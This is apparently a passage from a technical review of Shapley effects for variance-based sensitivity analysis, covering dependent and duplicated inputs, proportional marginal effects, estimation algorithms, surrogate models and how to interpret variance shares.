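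With three inputs, the Shapley effect may not lie between the first-order and total indices. Iooss and Prieur study f = X₁ + X₂X₃, where only X₁ and X₃ are correlated. If the inputs have variance 1 and r² = 0.5, the first-order and total indices of X₃ are both 0.5, but its Shapley effect is 0.583. X₃ adds 0.5 to the explained variance when it enters first or last, the only cases the two indices measure. It adds 1.5 when only X₂ is known, because it completes the product and helps predict X₁, and it adds nothing when only X₁ is known.

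### Changes of scale and impossible combinations

Owen and Prieur show that an input's Shapley effect stays the same if the analyst replaces the input with any one-to-one function of it. Someone who knows the logarithm of the river's flow also knows the flow, so every group of inputs explains as much variance as before. Two inputs that determine each other therefore have equal effects, because swapping one for the other in any group does not change how much variance the group explains.

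Owen and Prieur's extreme example is f = 10⁶X₁ + X₂ with X₁ = 10⁶X₂. The first term of f is a trillion times as large as the second, yet each input gets half of the variance. Owen and Prieur find this reasonable because f can be written as a function of either input alone. A reader who judges an input's importance by the size of its contribution to the formula will disagree.

The effects also remain defined when some combinations of inputs cannot occur. In Owen and Prieur's example, f is the weight of a sea turtle, X₁ records whether it is bearing eggs, and X₂ records whether it is male, so X₁ and X₂ cannot both be true. This is awkward for methods that hold one input fixed and redraw the other, because a turtle bearing eggs can only be female.

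Suppose half of the turtles are male, a quarter are females with eggs and a quarter are females without, and that they all weigh the same except that eggs add 4 kilograms. The variance is 3, and knowing whether a turtle has eggs explains all of it. Knowing the sex explains 1, because the average extra weight is 0 for males and 2 kilograms for females. The Shapley effects are ½ × (3 + 3 − 1) = 2.5 for eggs and 0.5 for sex. If males also weighed 4 kilograms more than females without eggs, sex would be the more important input, with 61% of the variance. In that case, Owen and Prieur's formula gives the larger share to whichever condition is more common, being male or having eggs.

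In the first version of the example, sex gets a sixth of the variance although the turtle's weight depends only on the eggs.

### An input that the function never uses

The Gaussian case gives the same result more simply. Set b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, so that f is X₁. X₂ explains r² of the variance if it enters first and adds nothing if it enters after X₁. Its share is the average of these, r²/2, and X₁ gets the remaining 1 − r²/2. At r = 0.9, an input that does not appear in f gets 40.5% of the variance. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022) call this "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*. It doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because X₂ adds r² to the empty group.

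This is a defect for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the code needs. Iooss and Prieur point out that a Shapley effect close to zero is still good evidence that an input doesn't matter, whether through interactions or through dependence. A large effect, however, is not evidence that f uses the input. Here the total index of X₂ is zero, which shows that f can be computed from the other inputs alone. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* lists a related limitation, that the effects cannot separate interaction from dependence. Two inputs each get half of the variance if they are independent with mean zero and f is their product, and also if they are perfect copies of each other.

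For someone interested in information, the credit to X₂ is correct. If X₁ is expensive to measure and X₂ is cheap, it is useful to know that X₂ alone would explain 81% of the variance at r = 0.9. The same property can help detect proxies. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, mention redlining, in which lenders turned down applicants by neighbourhood and so in effect by race. Even if a lending model does not take race as an input, an auditor can add race to the list of players, and a positive share shows that the model's output carries information about it. Kumar and colleagues trace this position to Adler and colleagues, who in 2018 proposed measuring the information in an input by how well the other inputs predict it. For the opposing view, they cite Merrick and Taly, who in 2019 called it paradoxical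 to credit an input that cannot change the output.

This disagreement is about what someone who knows only some of the inputs should assume about the rest. Explained variance uses the conditional approach, which draws the unknown inputs from their distribution given the known ones. The interventional approach draws them without regard to the known ones, as if someone had set the known inputs by hand. When f is X₁, the interventional prediction from X₂ is the mean of X₁ whatever the value of X₂. X₂ then adds nothing to any group of inputs, so its Shapley value is zero by the dummy axiom.

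Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a "catch-22". The conditional treatment requires modelling the distribution of the unknown inputs given each possible subset of known ones. There can be up to 2^d of these distributions, and they cannot be derived from f. The interventional treatment evaluates f on combinations that do not occur, such as male turtles with eggs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model trained on X₁, X₂ and a third input that always equals X₁X₂. Drawing the third input separately breaks that relation and produces cases unlike any in the training data, yet the model's outputs for them affect the shares. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this with models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair. The problem seems less serious for a simulator built on physical laws, which may compute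 valid outputs for combinations that are rare but possible.

Another drawback of the interventional approach is that it can give an input a negative share of the variance. In the linear example, the interventional prediction from a group of inputs is the sum of their terms b_iX_i, so the value of the group is the variance of that sum. This is the portfolio game from section 2, in which each input's share is cov(b_iX_i, f). For f = 2X₁ + X₂ at r = −0.8, the shares are 2.4 and −0.6, and the generalized ANOVA gave X₂ the same negative share. Conditional shares are never negative, but they can give a share to an input that f ignores, which interventional shares never do.

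### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues found a way to avoid both problems. They keep the conditional treatment but no longer give every order of entry the same weight. Their proportional marginal effects, or PME, start from the variance that remains on average when the inputs outside a group are known,

w(u) = E[var(f(X) | X_−u)].

Replacing explained variance by w does not change Shapley values (see section 2), but it does change the results here. Herin and colleagues choose w because w(u) is zero exactly when f can be computed without the inputs in u.

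Each order then gets a weight. For the order X₁, X₂, X₃, the weight is proportional to 1 / [w(X₁) × w(X₁, X₂) × w(X₁, X₂, X₃)], and the weights of all orders are scaled to add up to one. An input's PME is the weighted average of what it adds to w in each order. Orders that begin with weak inputs have small products and therefore large weights, and a weak input adds little when it enters early.

For f = 2X₁ + X₂ at r = 0.5, w is 3 for X₁, 0.75 for X₂ and 7 for both.

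| Order of entry | Product | Weight | X₁ adds | X₂ adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | 3 × 7 = 21 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| X₂, X₁ | 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 | 0.8 | 6.25 | 0.75 |
| Weighted average | | | 5.6 | 1.4 |

X₁ therefore gets 80% of the variance, compared with 66% under the Shapley value. With two inputs, the rule divides σ² in proportion to w(X₁) and w(X₂). In the linear case these are b₁²(1 − r²) and b₂²(1 − r²). The factor 1 − r² cancels, so X₁ gets a share of b₁²/(b₁² + b₂²), here 80%, at every correlation strictly between −1 and 1. X₂ gets nothing if b₂ = 0.

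Herin and colleagues note that, for any two players A and B, removing A changes B's Shapley value by the same amount as removing B changes A's. Under the proportional rule, the two values change by the same ratio instead. Herin and colleagues also prove that, if no input is a function of the others, PME give zero to every input in the largest set that f can be written without, and a positive amount to every other input.

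Proportional marginal effects (PME) can differ greatly from Shapley effects. In *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, Cho and Joseph (2026) consider f = X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, where X₁ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.9 and X₂ is independent of both. The Shapley share of X₃ is 0.2028, and its PME share is 0.0000005.

Herin and colleagues also tried both measures on a model of a robot arm with four segments, where f is the distance from the shoulder to the tip. They made the four angles strongly correlated and let no segment be longer than the one before it. From 2,000 simulated cases, they estimated that the length of the first segment accounts for 35% of the variance by Shapley effects and 48% by PME. This length ranked highest under both measures, and the fourth segment's length ranked lowest. The third segment's length fell from fourth under Shapley effects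 to seventh under PME, while the second angle rose from third to second. Herin and colleagues suggest using PME to find inputs that f doesn't need, and Shapley effects to see which inputs are related to the output, whether directly or through their dependence on other inputs.

PME require the value of w for all 2^d − 1 non-empty groups of inputs, which is 1,023 groups for ten inputs and over a million for twenty. Exact Shapley effects require the same values, so an analyst who has one measure can get the other without running the model again. Cho and Joseph reduce the computation by first selecting the inputs that seem to matter, then computing PME for only those and setting the rest to zero. They tested the selection step on a function with 100 inputs, five of them active, where a correct selection leaves 32 subsets instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Their method also handles noisy data, in which the estimated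 w of an unused input is almost never exactly zero.

PME also have conceptual drawbacks. They do not in general split interactions equally, even for independent inputs. If f = X₁ + X₁X₂, where the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the Shapley shares are 3/4 and 1/4 and the PME shares are 2/3 and 1/3. PME can also jump when r reaches 1. If f = X₁, the PME share of X₂ is zero at r = 0.999 but one half at r = 1, because each input then determines the other and nothing in the data distinguishes them. The Shapley share of X₂ approaches one half smoothly. When inputs are nearly identical, the PME ranking therefore depends on very small differences that may be hard to estimate.

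### A duplicated input

Kumar and colleagues raise a problem with the list of players. They work with a general value function, but the effect is easy to see with explained variance. Let f = A·B, where A and B are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Neither input alone explains any of the variance of f, which is 1, but together they explain all of it. Whichever input enters second adds 1, so each input's share is 1/2.

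Adding a third input C that is an exact copy of B leaves the function and its outputs unchanged. Knowing A and at least one of B and C is enough to explain the whole variance.

| Order of entry | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

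A's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the combined share of B and its copy C falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Because A and B interact, A's contribution depends on whether B is already known, and A is now less likely to enter before every version of B. With nine identical versions of B, A would get 90% of the variance. If f were A + B, there would be no interaction, so A would add 1 wherever it entered and keep its half, while B and C would get a quarter each.

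Exact copies are rare in practice, but near copies, such as readings of the same temperature from two sensors or income before and after tax, are common. Kumar and colleagues imagine an audit in which B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking variable that matches it perfectly. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list C as an input would report different Shapley values for the same function.

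The interventional treatment avoids this when f reads only A and B, giving C zero and the others a half each, but its shares depend on how the function is written. A model trained on all three inputs might just as well have learned A·(B + C)/2, which has the same output in every case that can occur. The interventional shares are then 5/12 for A and 7/24 each for B and C. Conditional shares are the same for both versions.

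Another proposal, by Frye and colleagues, uses causal knowledge to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B causes C, C always enters after B and gets nothing. Kumar and colleagues write that A and B would then get the same shares as without C, but this isn't true if the permitted orders have equal weight. Three orders in the table put B before C, and A adds 1 in two of them, so A still gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3.

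PME do better in this example. The duplicate breaks the assumption behind their guarantee, but their general definition still applies and gives 1/2 to A and 1/4 each to B and C. An analyst who knows about the duplicate can also treat B and C as one player, and the ordinary Shapley value then again gives shares of 1/2 and 1/2. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.95 are harder to handle, because the analyst has to decide whether they are one player or two, and the shares depend on that decision.

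## Estimating the shares from model runs or from data

In the examples so far, formulas gave the explained variance of every group of inputs. An analyst with a real simulator has to estimate it. If the inputs are independent and the model is fast, a short algorithm by Takashi Goda estimates all the shares at once. If the inputs are dependent, the analyst also needs a way to draw some inputs given the values of the others. If the model is slow, or if there is only a table of past cases, the analyst can compare similar cases or fit a surrogate, which is a fast approximation of the model. Beyond about twenty inputs, there are too many groups to evaluate one by one, so the analyst has to sample orders of entry or use a surrogate with a special structure.

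### Sampling orders with an outer and an inner loop

Song, Nelson and Staum's algorithm, from *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, works for dependent inputs. It draws m random orders of the inputs instead of listing all d! orders. The value of a group u is w(u) from section 3, the average variance that remains when the inputs outside u are known. For each order, the algorithm runs as follows.

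1. Start with the empty group, whose value is zero, and add the inputs one at a time.
2. For each new group u, draw values for the inputs outside u. This is the outer loop.
3. Hold those values fixed and draw the inputs in u several times from their distribution given the fixed values. Run the model on each combination and take the sample variance of the outputs. This is the inner loop.
4. Credit the newest input with the change in value since the previous group. The last input gets whatever remains of the total variance, which a separate set of runs estimates.

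Each input's share is its average credit over the m orders. With N_I inner draws, N_O outer draws and N_v runs for the total variance, Iooss and Prieur give the cost as

N_I × N_O × m × (d − 1) + N_v model runs.

Song and colleagues recommend three inner draws and one outer draw. One outer draw gives a very noisy value for each group, but the noise averages out over the orders. Sampling another order also reduces the error from sampling only some orders, which extra outer draws for an order already sampled cannot do. Broto, Bachoc and Depecker (2018), in *Variance reduction for estimation of Shapley effects*, prove that one outer draw and as many orders as possible give the smallest variance for a fixed number of runs, provided the group estimates are unbiased and independent. However, the analyst gets no accurate value for any single group, and so no accurate Sobol' indices.

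With 11 inputs and 10,000 orderings of the inputs, the algorithm needs about 300,000 model runs. Going through every ordering of just ten inputs would take at least 98 million runs.

### Why the remaining variance is easier to estimate

The algorithm can use w because w gives the same Shapley values as explained variance (see section 2), whether or not the inputs are independent. Mazo and Tournier (2024), in *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis*, call this property self-duality.

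The two forms differ in bias when the inner sample is small. The sample variance of three outputs, with a divisor of two, is correct on average, so the estimate of w is unbiased. An analyst could instead estimate explained variance directly by averaging the three inner outputs for each outer draw and taking the variance of those averages, but noise in the averages biases the result upward by a third of the remaining variance.

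In the flood simulator from section 1, the flow explains 4 units of the variance and leaves 2 unexplained. With three inner draws, the direct estimate of the explained variance therefore averages 4 + 2/3 for the flow and 1 + 5/3 for the dyke. This gives shares of 4 and 2 instead of the correct 4.5 and 1.5. More outer draws reduce the scatter around the wrong shares but don't correct them. To do that, the analyst would have to take more inner draws, subtract the noise or switch to w.

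### Visiting every group once

Adding the inputs in different orders often forms the same groups. Ten inputs have more than 36 million pairs of an order and an input, but only 1,024 groups. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo, 2020) estimates the value of each group once, computes the Möbius weights described in section 2, and divides each weight equally among the members of its group. For k inputs, this takes 2^k blocks of N model runs instead of k!·k.

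When the inputs are independent, the group values can be estimated with a design known as pick-and-freeze. The analyst draws two independent samples of N cases, A and B. For each group u, the analyst copies the values of the inputs in u from B into A, leaves the other inputs unchanged, and runs the model again. The estimate of w(u) is half the mean squared change in the output. In the flood simulator, redrawing the flow changes the damage half of the time at either dyke height, by 6 when the dyke is low and by 2 when it is high. The mean squared change is (18 + 2)/2 = 10, so the flow's total index is 5. An input that the model does not use gets a share of exactly zero, because copying it changes nothing.

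Plischke and colleagues tested the method on the Ishigami function, a standard test case:

f = sin X₁ + 7 sin² X₂ + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin X₁,

with independent inputs uniform between −π and π. The true shares are 0.436, 0.442 and 0.122. They added a fourth input that the function ignores. With 15,360 runs, the squared errors of the four shares summed to 0.0001, a typical error of half a percentage point per share. The version of Song and colleagues' algorithm that goes through all the orders used 14,848 runs and had a total squared error of 0.0035, or about three points per share.

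Plischke and colleagues also improved the order-by-order algorithm with pick-and-freeze, evenly spread sample points and a lookup table for groups it had already evaluated. Its error was then just as small, so visiting each group once does not explain the gain in accuracy. The Möbius calculation mainly saves bookkeeping. On a function with 15 inputs it took about 30 seconds, while the improved order-by-order algorithm completed less than 1% of its work in that time. The Möbius calculation still needs about 2^k × N model runs, which is 67 million for 15 inputs and N = 2,048. Plischke and colleagues put the limit at about 20 inputs, even for a model that takes almost no time to run.

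Broto and colleagues also visit every group, but they use the outer and inner loops and give some groups more runs than others. In the Shapley formula, a group of one or nine inputs out of ten counts for more than a group of five. They therefore set the number of outer draws for u to

N_u = N_total / [3(d − 1) × C(d, |u|)],

where N_total is the budget of model runs and 3 is the number of inner draws. With ten inputs and 54,000 runs, each single input gets 200 outer draws and each group of five gets eight. They tested this on the sum of ten correlated Gaussian inputs. The total squared error was 0.0059, about 2.4 percentage points per share, which was smaller than the error from random orders at the same cost.

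### Independent inputs and a fast model

In *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, Goda combines random orders with pick-and-freeze. The algorithm draws two independent cases, x and y, and a random order. It runs the model at x, then replaces the inputs of x with those of y one at a time, in the chosen order, and runs the model after each replacement. If F is the output at x, and F⁻ and F⁺ are the outputs before and after replacing input j, then j's credit is

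½(F − F⁺)² − ½(F − F⁻)².

In the flood simulator, let x be a high flow with a low dyke and y a low flow with a high dyke. Changing x to y one input at a time, starting with the dyke, gives outputs of 6, 2 and 0. The dyke's credit is ½ × 4² = 8, and the flow's is ½ × 6² − 8 = 10. Averaged over all pairs of cases and both orders, the credits are 4.5 for the flow and 1.5 for the dyke.

Each repetition takes d + 1 runs, so N repetitions take (d + 1)N. The credits within a repetition sum to ½(f(x) − f(y))², whose expected value is the variance σ², so the estimated shares sum to an unbiased estimate of σ². If the output has a finite fourth moment, the spread of an input's N credits also gives a confidence interval for its share without further runs.

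Goda tested the algorithm on a ten-input version of the Sobol' product function from section 1. With the same number of runs, its summed squared error was about a tenth of that of Song and colleagues' random-order algorithm. The improvement was largest for weak inputs. Song and colleagues' algorithm estimates the values of two successive groups from separate runs and subtracts them, so the estimate of even a tiny share contains the noise from two large numbers. Goda's algorithm estimates the difference directly from shared runs.

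Mazo and Tournier instead run the model for all 2^d groups at each draw, which gives confidence intervals for every interaction as well as for the shares. They applied this to a 12-input model of cell fate, where each draw takes 4,096 runs. They suggest Goda's algorithm for analysts who need only the Shapley effects.

### Working from a fixed data set

All of these methods run the model on new combinations of inputs. An analyst who has only a table of cases can't hold some inputs fixed and redraw the rest. Broto and colleagues use near matches instead. To estimate w(u), they pick a case from the table, find the two other cases closest to it in the inputs outside u, and take the variance of the three outputs. They repeat this for many cases and average the results. The method doesn't need new model runs or a formula for the inputs' joint distribution.

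For the sum of ten Gaussians, a table of 10,000 cases gave a total squared error of 0.0074, not much worse than the 0.0059 with the true distribution. But Broto and colleagues can guarantee only that the error in w(u) shrinks roughly as N^(−1/(2q)), where q is the number of inputs outside u, because near matches are hard to find when they must agree on many inputs. With nine such inputs, halving the guaranteed error would take about 260,000 times as much data.

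Broto and colleagues also applied the method to 1,041 measurements of ozone concentration with nine inputs, including forecasts of ozone and temperature. The inputs explained only about 57% of the variance of the measured ozone, so the ozone was not a function of them. They therefore fitted three machine-learning models and divided the variance of the fitted values. All three models gave similar shares, with the temperature forecast first and the ozone forecast second. These shares describe the fitted models and exclude the 43% of the variance that the inputs did not explain.

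The ozone study also gives a measure of the matching error. A fitted model's output is a function of the nine inputs, so together they explain all of its variance, a share of 1. The nearest-neighbour estimates of this share were 0.91, 0.93 and 0.90. Broto and colleagues take these values as a sign that the models did not overfit, but the shortfall of 7 to 10% also shows how much the method misses when cases must match on all nine inputs.

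| Method | What it requires | Model runs | Typical error per share in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders with two loops (Song and colleagues) | Draws of some inputs given the others | 3m(d − 1) + N_v | 3 points, Ishigami function, all orders |
| Every group once (Plischke and colleagues) | As above, or independent inputs | about 2^d × N | 0.5 points, Ishigami function |
| Every group, unequal effort (Broto and colleagues) | Draws of some inputs given the others | A chosen budget | 2.4 points, sum of ten Gaussians |
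| One-at-a-time replacement (Goda) | Independent inputs | (d + 1)N | About a third of that with random orders, Sobol' function |
| Nearest neighbours (Broto and colleagues) | A table of cases | None | 2.7 points, sum of ten Gaussians |

### Surrogate models

When a simulator takes hours per run, even the algorithms that need the fewest runs take too long. Analysts usually run the simulator a few hundred times, fit a surrogate model to the results, and estimate the shares from the surrogate, which they can evaluate millions of times. Iooss and Prieur use a Gaussian process, which predicts the output at a new point from the outputs at similar points. They measure its quality by Q², the fraction of the output variance that it predicts at points left out of the fitting.

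On the Ishigami function with two correlated inputs, surrogates fitted to 50, 100 and 200 runs had Q² values of 0.78, 0.88 and 0.98. The estimated shares were accurate at 0.98 but lost accuracy quickly as Q² fell. Iooss and Prieur then studied an ultrasonic inspection of a weld, using 500 runs of a simulator with 11 inputs. The surrogate had a Q² of 0.87, and 10,000 random orders of the inputs gave 95% confidence intervals about four percentage points wide. Those intervals include the error from sampling orders, but not the error from replacing the simulator with the surrogate.

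The algorithms divide the variance of the surrogate, so the shares leave out any behaviour the surrogate misses. For example, the function f = X₁ + X₂ + 2X₂X₃ from section 2 has true shares of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. A surrogate without interactions would learn X₁ + X₂ and give shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Running the surrogate more times would not correct this. A Q² of about one third would reveal the problem here, but a surrogate that misses only a small interaction can have a high Q² and still give a weak input much too small a share.

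Bennett reports a milder case in *ShapleyX*. A polynomial surrogate fitted to 256 runs of a six-input product function gave shares within 1.3 percentage points of the truth. However, three of the six true shares lay outside their 95% intervals, and the surrogate gave one input 2.5% of the variance instead of 3.3%. Bennett computed the intervals by resampling with only the polynomial terms that the fit had selected, so the intervals probably leave out the error from choosing the wrong terms.

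The analyst can calculate the shares exactly with some surrogates. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian process that consists of functional ANOVA terms, one for each group of inputs. Each group's variance component comes from a product with one factor per input in the group. An input's Shapley effect is the sum of these products over all the groups that contain it, each divided by the group's size.

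This sum has exponentially many terms, but nobody has to list them. For three numbers a, b and c, the sum of the products of all pairs is

ab + ac + bc = ½[(a + b + c)² − (a² + b² + c²)],

which requires only the sum of the numbers and the sum of their squares. Newton's identities extend this to products of any size, and the computing time then grows with the square of the number of inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues report timings for a companion algorithm that explains single predictions. It handled 100 inputs in a few seconds, while listing all the groups took over 2,600 seconds for 22 inputs and did not finish within five hours for 25. The shares are exact for the surrogate, not for the simulator behind it, and the calculation treats the inputs as independent.

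*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) deals with more than ten dependent inputs, but for a special output that equals 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose the analyst has already estimated the failure probability p and has a sample of failing cases. The fraction of the variance that a group u explains is then

p/(1 − p) × (E[p_fail(X_u) / p(X_u)] − 1),

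where p_fail is the density of the inputs among failures, p( ) is their density overall, and the average is over failing cases. In the flood simulator, let failure mean a damage of 6, so that p = 1/4. Every failure has a high flow, which is twice as common among failures as overall, so the flow explains (1/3) × (2 − 1) = 1/3 of the variance. The same holds for a low dyke, and each input's share is one half.

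This method estimates the densities from the failing cases and averages over random orders, without running the simulator again. Any bias in the estimated densities carries over to the shares. The method's error bound also needs no new runs, but it covers only how far an estimate is from its own long-run average, so it can be narrow even when the estimated densities are wrong.

### How the estimates go wrong

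Too few inner draws bias the shares only if the analyst estimates explained variance directly, as in the flood example, where the shares came out as 4 and 2. Those shares are wrong even though they sum to 6 and neither is negative. The analyst can detect the error by doubling the number of inner draws and checking whether the shares move by more than their confidence intervals allow.

A true Shapley effect cannot be negative, so errors that produce negative estimates are easy to spot. They usually come from sampling noise around a share close to zero. Individual credits in Goda's algorithm can be negative. If the outputs along the path are 2, 6 and 0, for example, the credits are 8 and −6. Iooss and Prieur found some negative shares in the weld study, and Broto and colleagues found one for the holiday variable in the ozone data. If the confidence interval includes zero, the analyst can treat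 the input as unimportant or run more cases. An interval entirely below zero points to a mistake in the formula or the code.

With independent inputs, an estimated share below the first-order index or above the total index also indicates an error, though the error may be in the estimate of the index. Plischke and colleagues studied a model of how fast a wildfire spreads, whose output ranges over several orders of magnitude. Even with blocks of 16,384 runs, two standard formulas gave different first-order and total indices, while the Shapley effects were fairly stable. With dependent inputs, this check no longer works, because a correct share can be below the first-order index or above the total index. When Plischke and colleagues gave wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel a rank correlation of −0.8, the Shapley effect of moisture was both below its first-order index and above its total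 index.

Checking that the shares sum to the variance is useful for only some methods. With Goda's algorithm, the analyst can compare the sum with a separate estimate of the variance, and a large gap means that N is too small. In Song and colleagues' algorithm, the last input in each order gets the remainder, so the shares always sum to the variance, even if every one of them is wrong. With a surrogate, the analyst should compare the sum with the variance of the simulator's own outputs, because the shares always sum to the surrogate's variance.

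Pick-and-freeze can estimate w(u) as half the mean squared change when the inputs are independent, but this formula is no longer valid once they are correlated. Plischke and colleagues found that on the Ishigami function, its shares differed from those of a second, still valid formula as soon as the correlation was not zero. Computing the shares both ways takes little extra computation and can reveal the mistake.

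A wrong joint distribution is harder to detect, because the algorithm still gives correct shares, but for a different problem. For f = 2X₁ + X₂, where both inputs have unit variance and their correlation is 0.5, the share of X₁ is 0.66. An analyst who assumes independence will get 0.80, and the shares will still be nonnegative and sum to 1. One sign of the error is that the simulated outputs have a variance of 5, while outputs for real cases would have a variance of 7.

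The analyst can also test the sampler. If it draws X_u correctly given the other inputs, replacing X_u in real cases with fresh draws should leave the joint distribution unchanged. If plots or correlations change after the replacement, the sampler is wrong. Ignoring dependence between inputs can change the results a lot. An earlier study of the weld treated all the inputs as independent and gave one elastic coefficient an effect of more than 9%, while Iooss and Prieur included the correlations between grain orientations and found a share below 3%. The studies also used different indices and surrogates, so dependence may not account for the whole difference.

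## Reading a share of variance

In the running example, f = X₁ + X₂ + 2X₂X₃ with independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, X₃ has a Shapley effect of 2 out of a variance of 6. This effect is the average reduction in expected variance from learning X₃, taken over all orders of entry (section 2), and no single order gives a reduction of 2. If an analyst learns X₃ first, the expected variance stays at 6, because X₃ matters only through its product with X₂. If the analyst already knows X₁ and X₂, the expected variance is 4, and learning X₃ removes all of it.

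The effects of several inputs also do not always add up to the variance that learning them together would remove. X₁ and X₂ have effects of 1 and 3, which sum to 4, but learning both removes only 2 of the 6 units of variance. The other 4 remain because the product is still unpredictable without X₃. The sum is certain to be right only for the full set of inputs.

### Matching the index to the decision

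Iooss and Prieur list four purposes of sensitivity analysis, taken from earlier work: choosing which input to learn more about, finding inputs that can be held fixed, reducing the output variance to a target, and finding the inputs responsible for outputs in a particular region, such as failures. The first three require different numbers, none of which is the Shapley effect.

| Decision | Number to use | Running example |
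|---|---|---|
| Which one input to measure next | First-order index | X₁ or X₂ (1 each), not X₃ (0) |
| Which input to leave at a fixed value | Total index | X₁ (1), not X₂ (5) or X₃ (4) |
| Which inputs to measure to reach a target variance | Explained variance of each group | X₂ and X₃ together leave 1 |
| How to divide the whole variance among the inputs | Shapley effect | 1, 3 and 2 |

The best next measurement depends on what the analyst already knows. Measuring X₃ first removes no variance, but once X₂ is known, measuring X₃ removes 4 units of variance, while measuring X₁ removes only 1. An analyst who can make two measurements should therefore compare pairs of inputs instead of taking the two with the highest first-order indices.

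Iooss and Prieur conclude that Shapley effects can identify inputs to fix at a constant value, but can only imprecisely guide the choice of which inputs to measure, because each effect combines an input's individual contribution with its interactions. Shapley effects are not suitable for working out how to reach a target variance, because each effect includes contributions from other inputs.

Even for fixing inputs, the analyst needs to know how small an effect must be. An input's total index is the share of variance it adds when it enters last. In a model with d inputs, this happens in 1/d of the possible orders, and the input's contributions in the other orders are never negative. The total index is therefore at most d times the Shapley effect, whether or not the inputs are independent. With ten inputs, an effect of 1% guarantees only that the total index is no more than 10%. A product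 of ten independent inputs with mean zero reaches the limit, because each input has a Shapley effect of 10% but fixing any one of them at zero removes all the variance.

*Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* makes the opposite complaint, that first-order and total indices can misrepresent an input's importance even when an analyst uses both. The criticism is fair when the two indices serve as a summary of importance, because they don't settle how to count interactions. It is weaker when the analyst has a particular decision to make, because the analyst can then use each index to answer a specific question.

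Dependence between inputs makes it harder to choose what to measure. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque (2018) used a linear model with correlated inputs to compare Shapley effects with four Sobol' indices per input, some including and some excluding the effects of the input's dependence on the others. The rankings conflicted, and they concluded that neither the four indices nor the Shapley effects properly determine which input to prioritize. Part of the difficulty is that "prioritize" can mean two things. If the analyst can find out an input's true value, the first-order index still gives the expected reduction in variance, because the law of total variance does not require independence. If the analyst instead plans to narrow the input's distribution, for example through stricter manufacturing tolerances, the result depends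 on how the correlated inputs change, which no index computed from the old distribution can show.

A variance share also doesn't show whether increasing an input raises or lowers the output. For example, replacing X₁ by −X₁ in the formula changes none of the effects. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) recommend variance-based indices for screening inputs at the start of a study, and plots or other tools for showing the direction of an input's effect. Increasing X₃ raises the output when X₂ is positive and lowers it when X₂ is negative, so X₃ has no single direction to report.

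### The inputs' distributions

Shapley effects depend on both the function and the distribution of its inputs. If the standard deviation of X₃ in the running example doubles, the variance of the product rises from 4 to 16 and the total from 6 to 18. The share of X₃ rises from 33% to 44%. The share of X₂ stays at 50% because X₂ gets half of the larger interaction. The share of X₁ falls from 17% to 6%, although neither X₁ nor its role in the formula has changed.

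Widening an input's distribution usually increases its share of the variance, but not always. If the output depends only on whether the input is above or below its median, stretching the distribution around that median does not change its share.

Shares of variance depend on the location of the inputs' distribution as well as its width. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2023) illustrates this with measles. In its example, people exposed to the disease catch it with probability 0.90 if they are not immunized and 0.03 if they are, and people not exposed have a probability of zero. Only the 0.03 is an official estimate, and the others are hypothetical. Exposure matters more when most people are neither exposed nor immune, and immunity matters more when most are both.

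The reversal can be large when measured by Shapley effects. In this example, the output is a person's probability of catching measles, and exposure and immunity are independent. If 10% of people are exposed and 10% are immune, exposure accounts for 94% of the variance. If 90% are exposed and 90% are immune, immunity accounts for 93%. The biology is the same in both populations, and so is the variance of each input, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

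The choice of distribution needs particular care when the inputs are design parameters instead of uncertain quantities. Palar and colleagues note that engineers can still compute the indices by treating such parameters as random, typically uniform over the design space. Doubling the range of wing angles will then usually increase wing angle's share of the variance. The new share is correct for the new range, but it depends on that range as well as on the wing. Likewise, when new measurements narrow one input's distribution, the analyst has to recompute every share.

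### The output's scale

Re-expressing an input, for example as its logarithm, leaves the shares unchanged (section 3), but re-expressing the output changes them unless only its units or zero point change.

Let Y = exp(X₁ + X₂), where the inputs are independent and normal with standard deviations 1 and 2. On the log scale, the output is X₁ + X₂, which has variance 1 + 4 = 5 and no interaction, so X₁ accounts for 20% of the variance by every index.

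On the original scale, Y is the product of exp(X₁) and exp(X₂). For a normal input with variance s², the variance of its exponential divided by its squared mean is exp(s²) − 1. In units of the squared mean of Y, the variance components are therefore

- e − 1 = 1.7 for input 1;
- e⁴ − 1 = 53.6 for input 2;
- (e − 1)(e⁴ − 1) = 92.1 for the two jointly.

They sum to e⁵ − 1 = 147.4. Input 1's Shapley value is 1.7 + 46.0 = 47.8, or about 32% of the total. Its first-order index is 1% and its total index is 64%. The exponential turns the sum into a product, so a high X₂ magnifies every change in X₁. Input 1's Shapley value includes half of the variance from this interaction.

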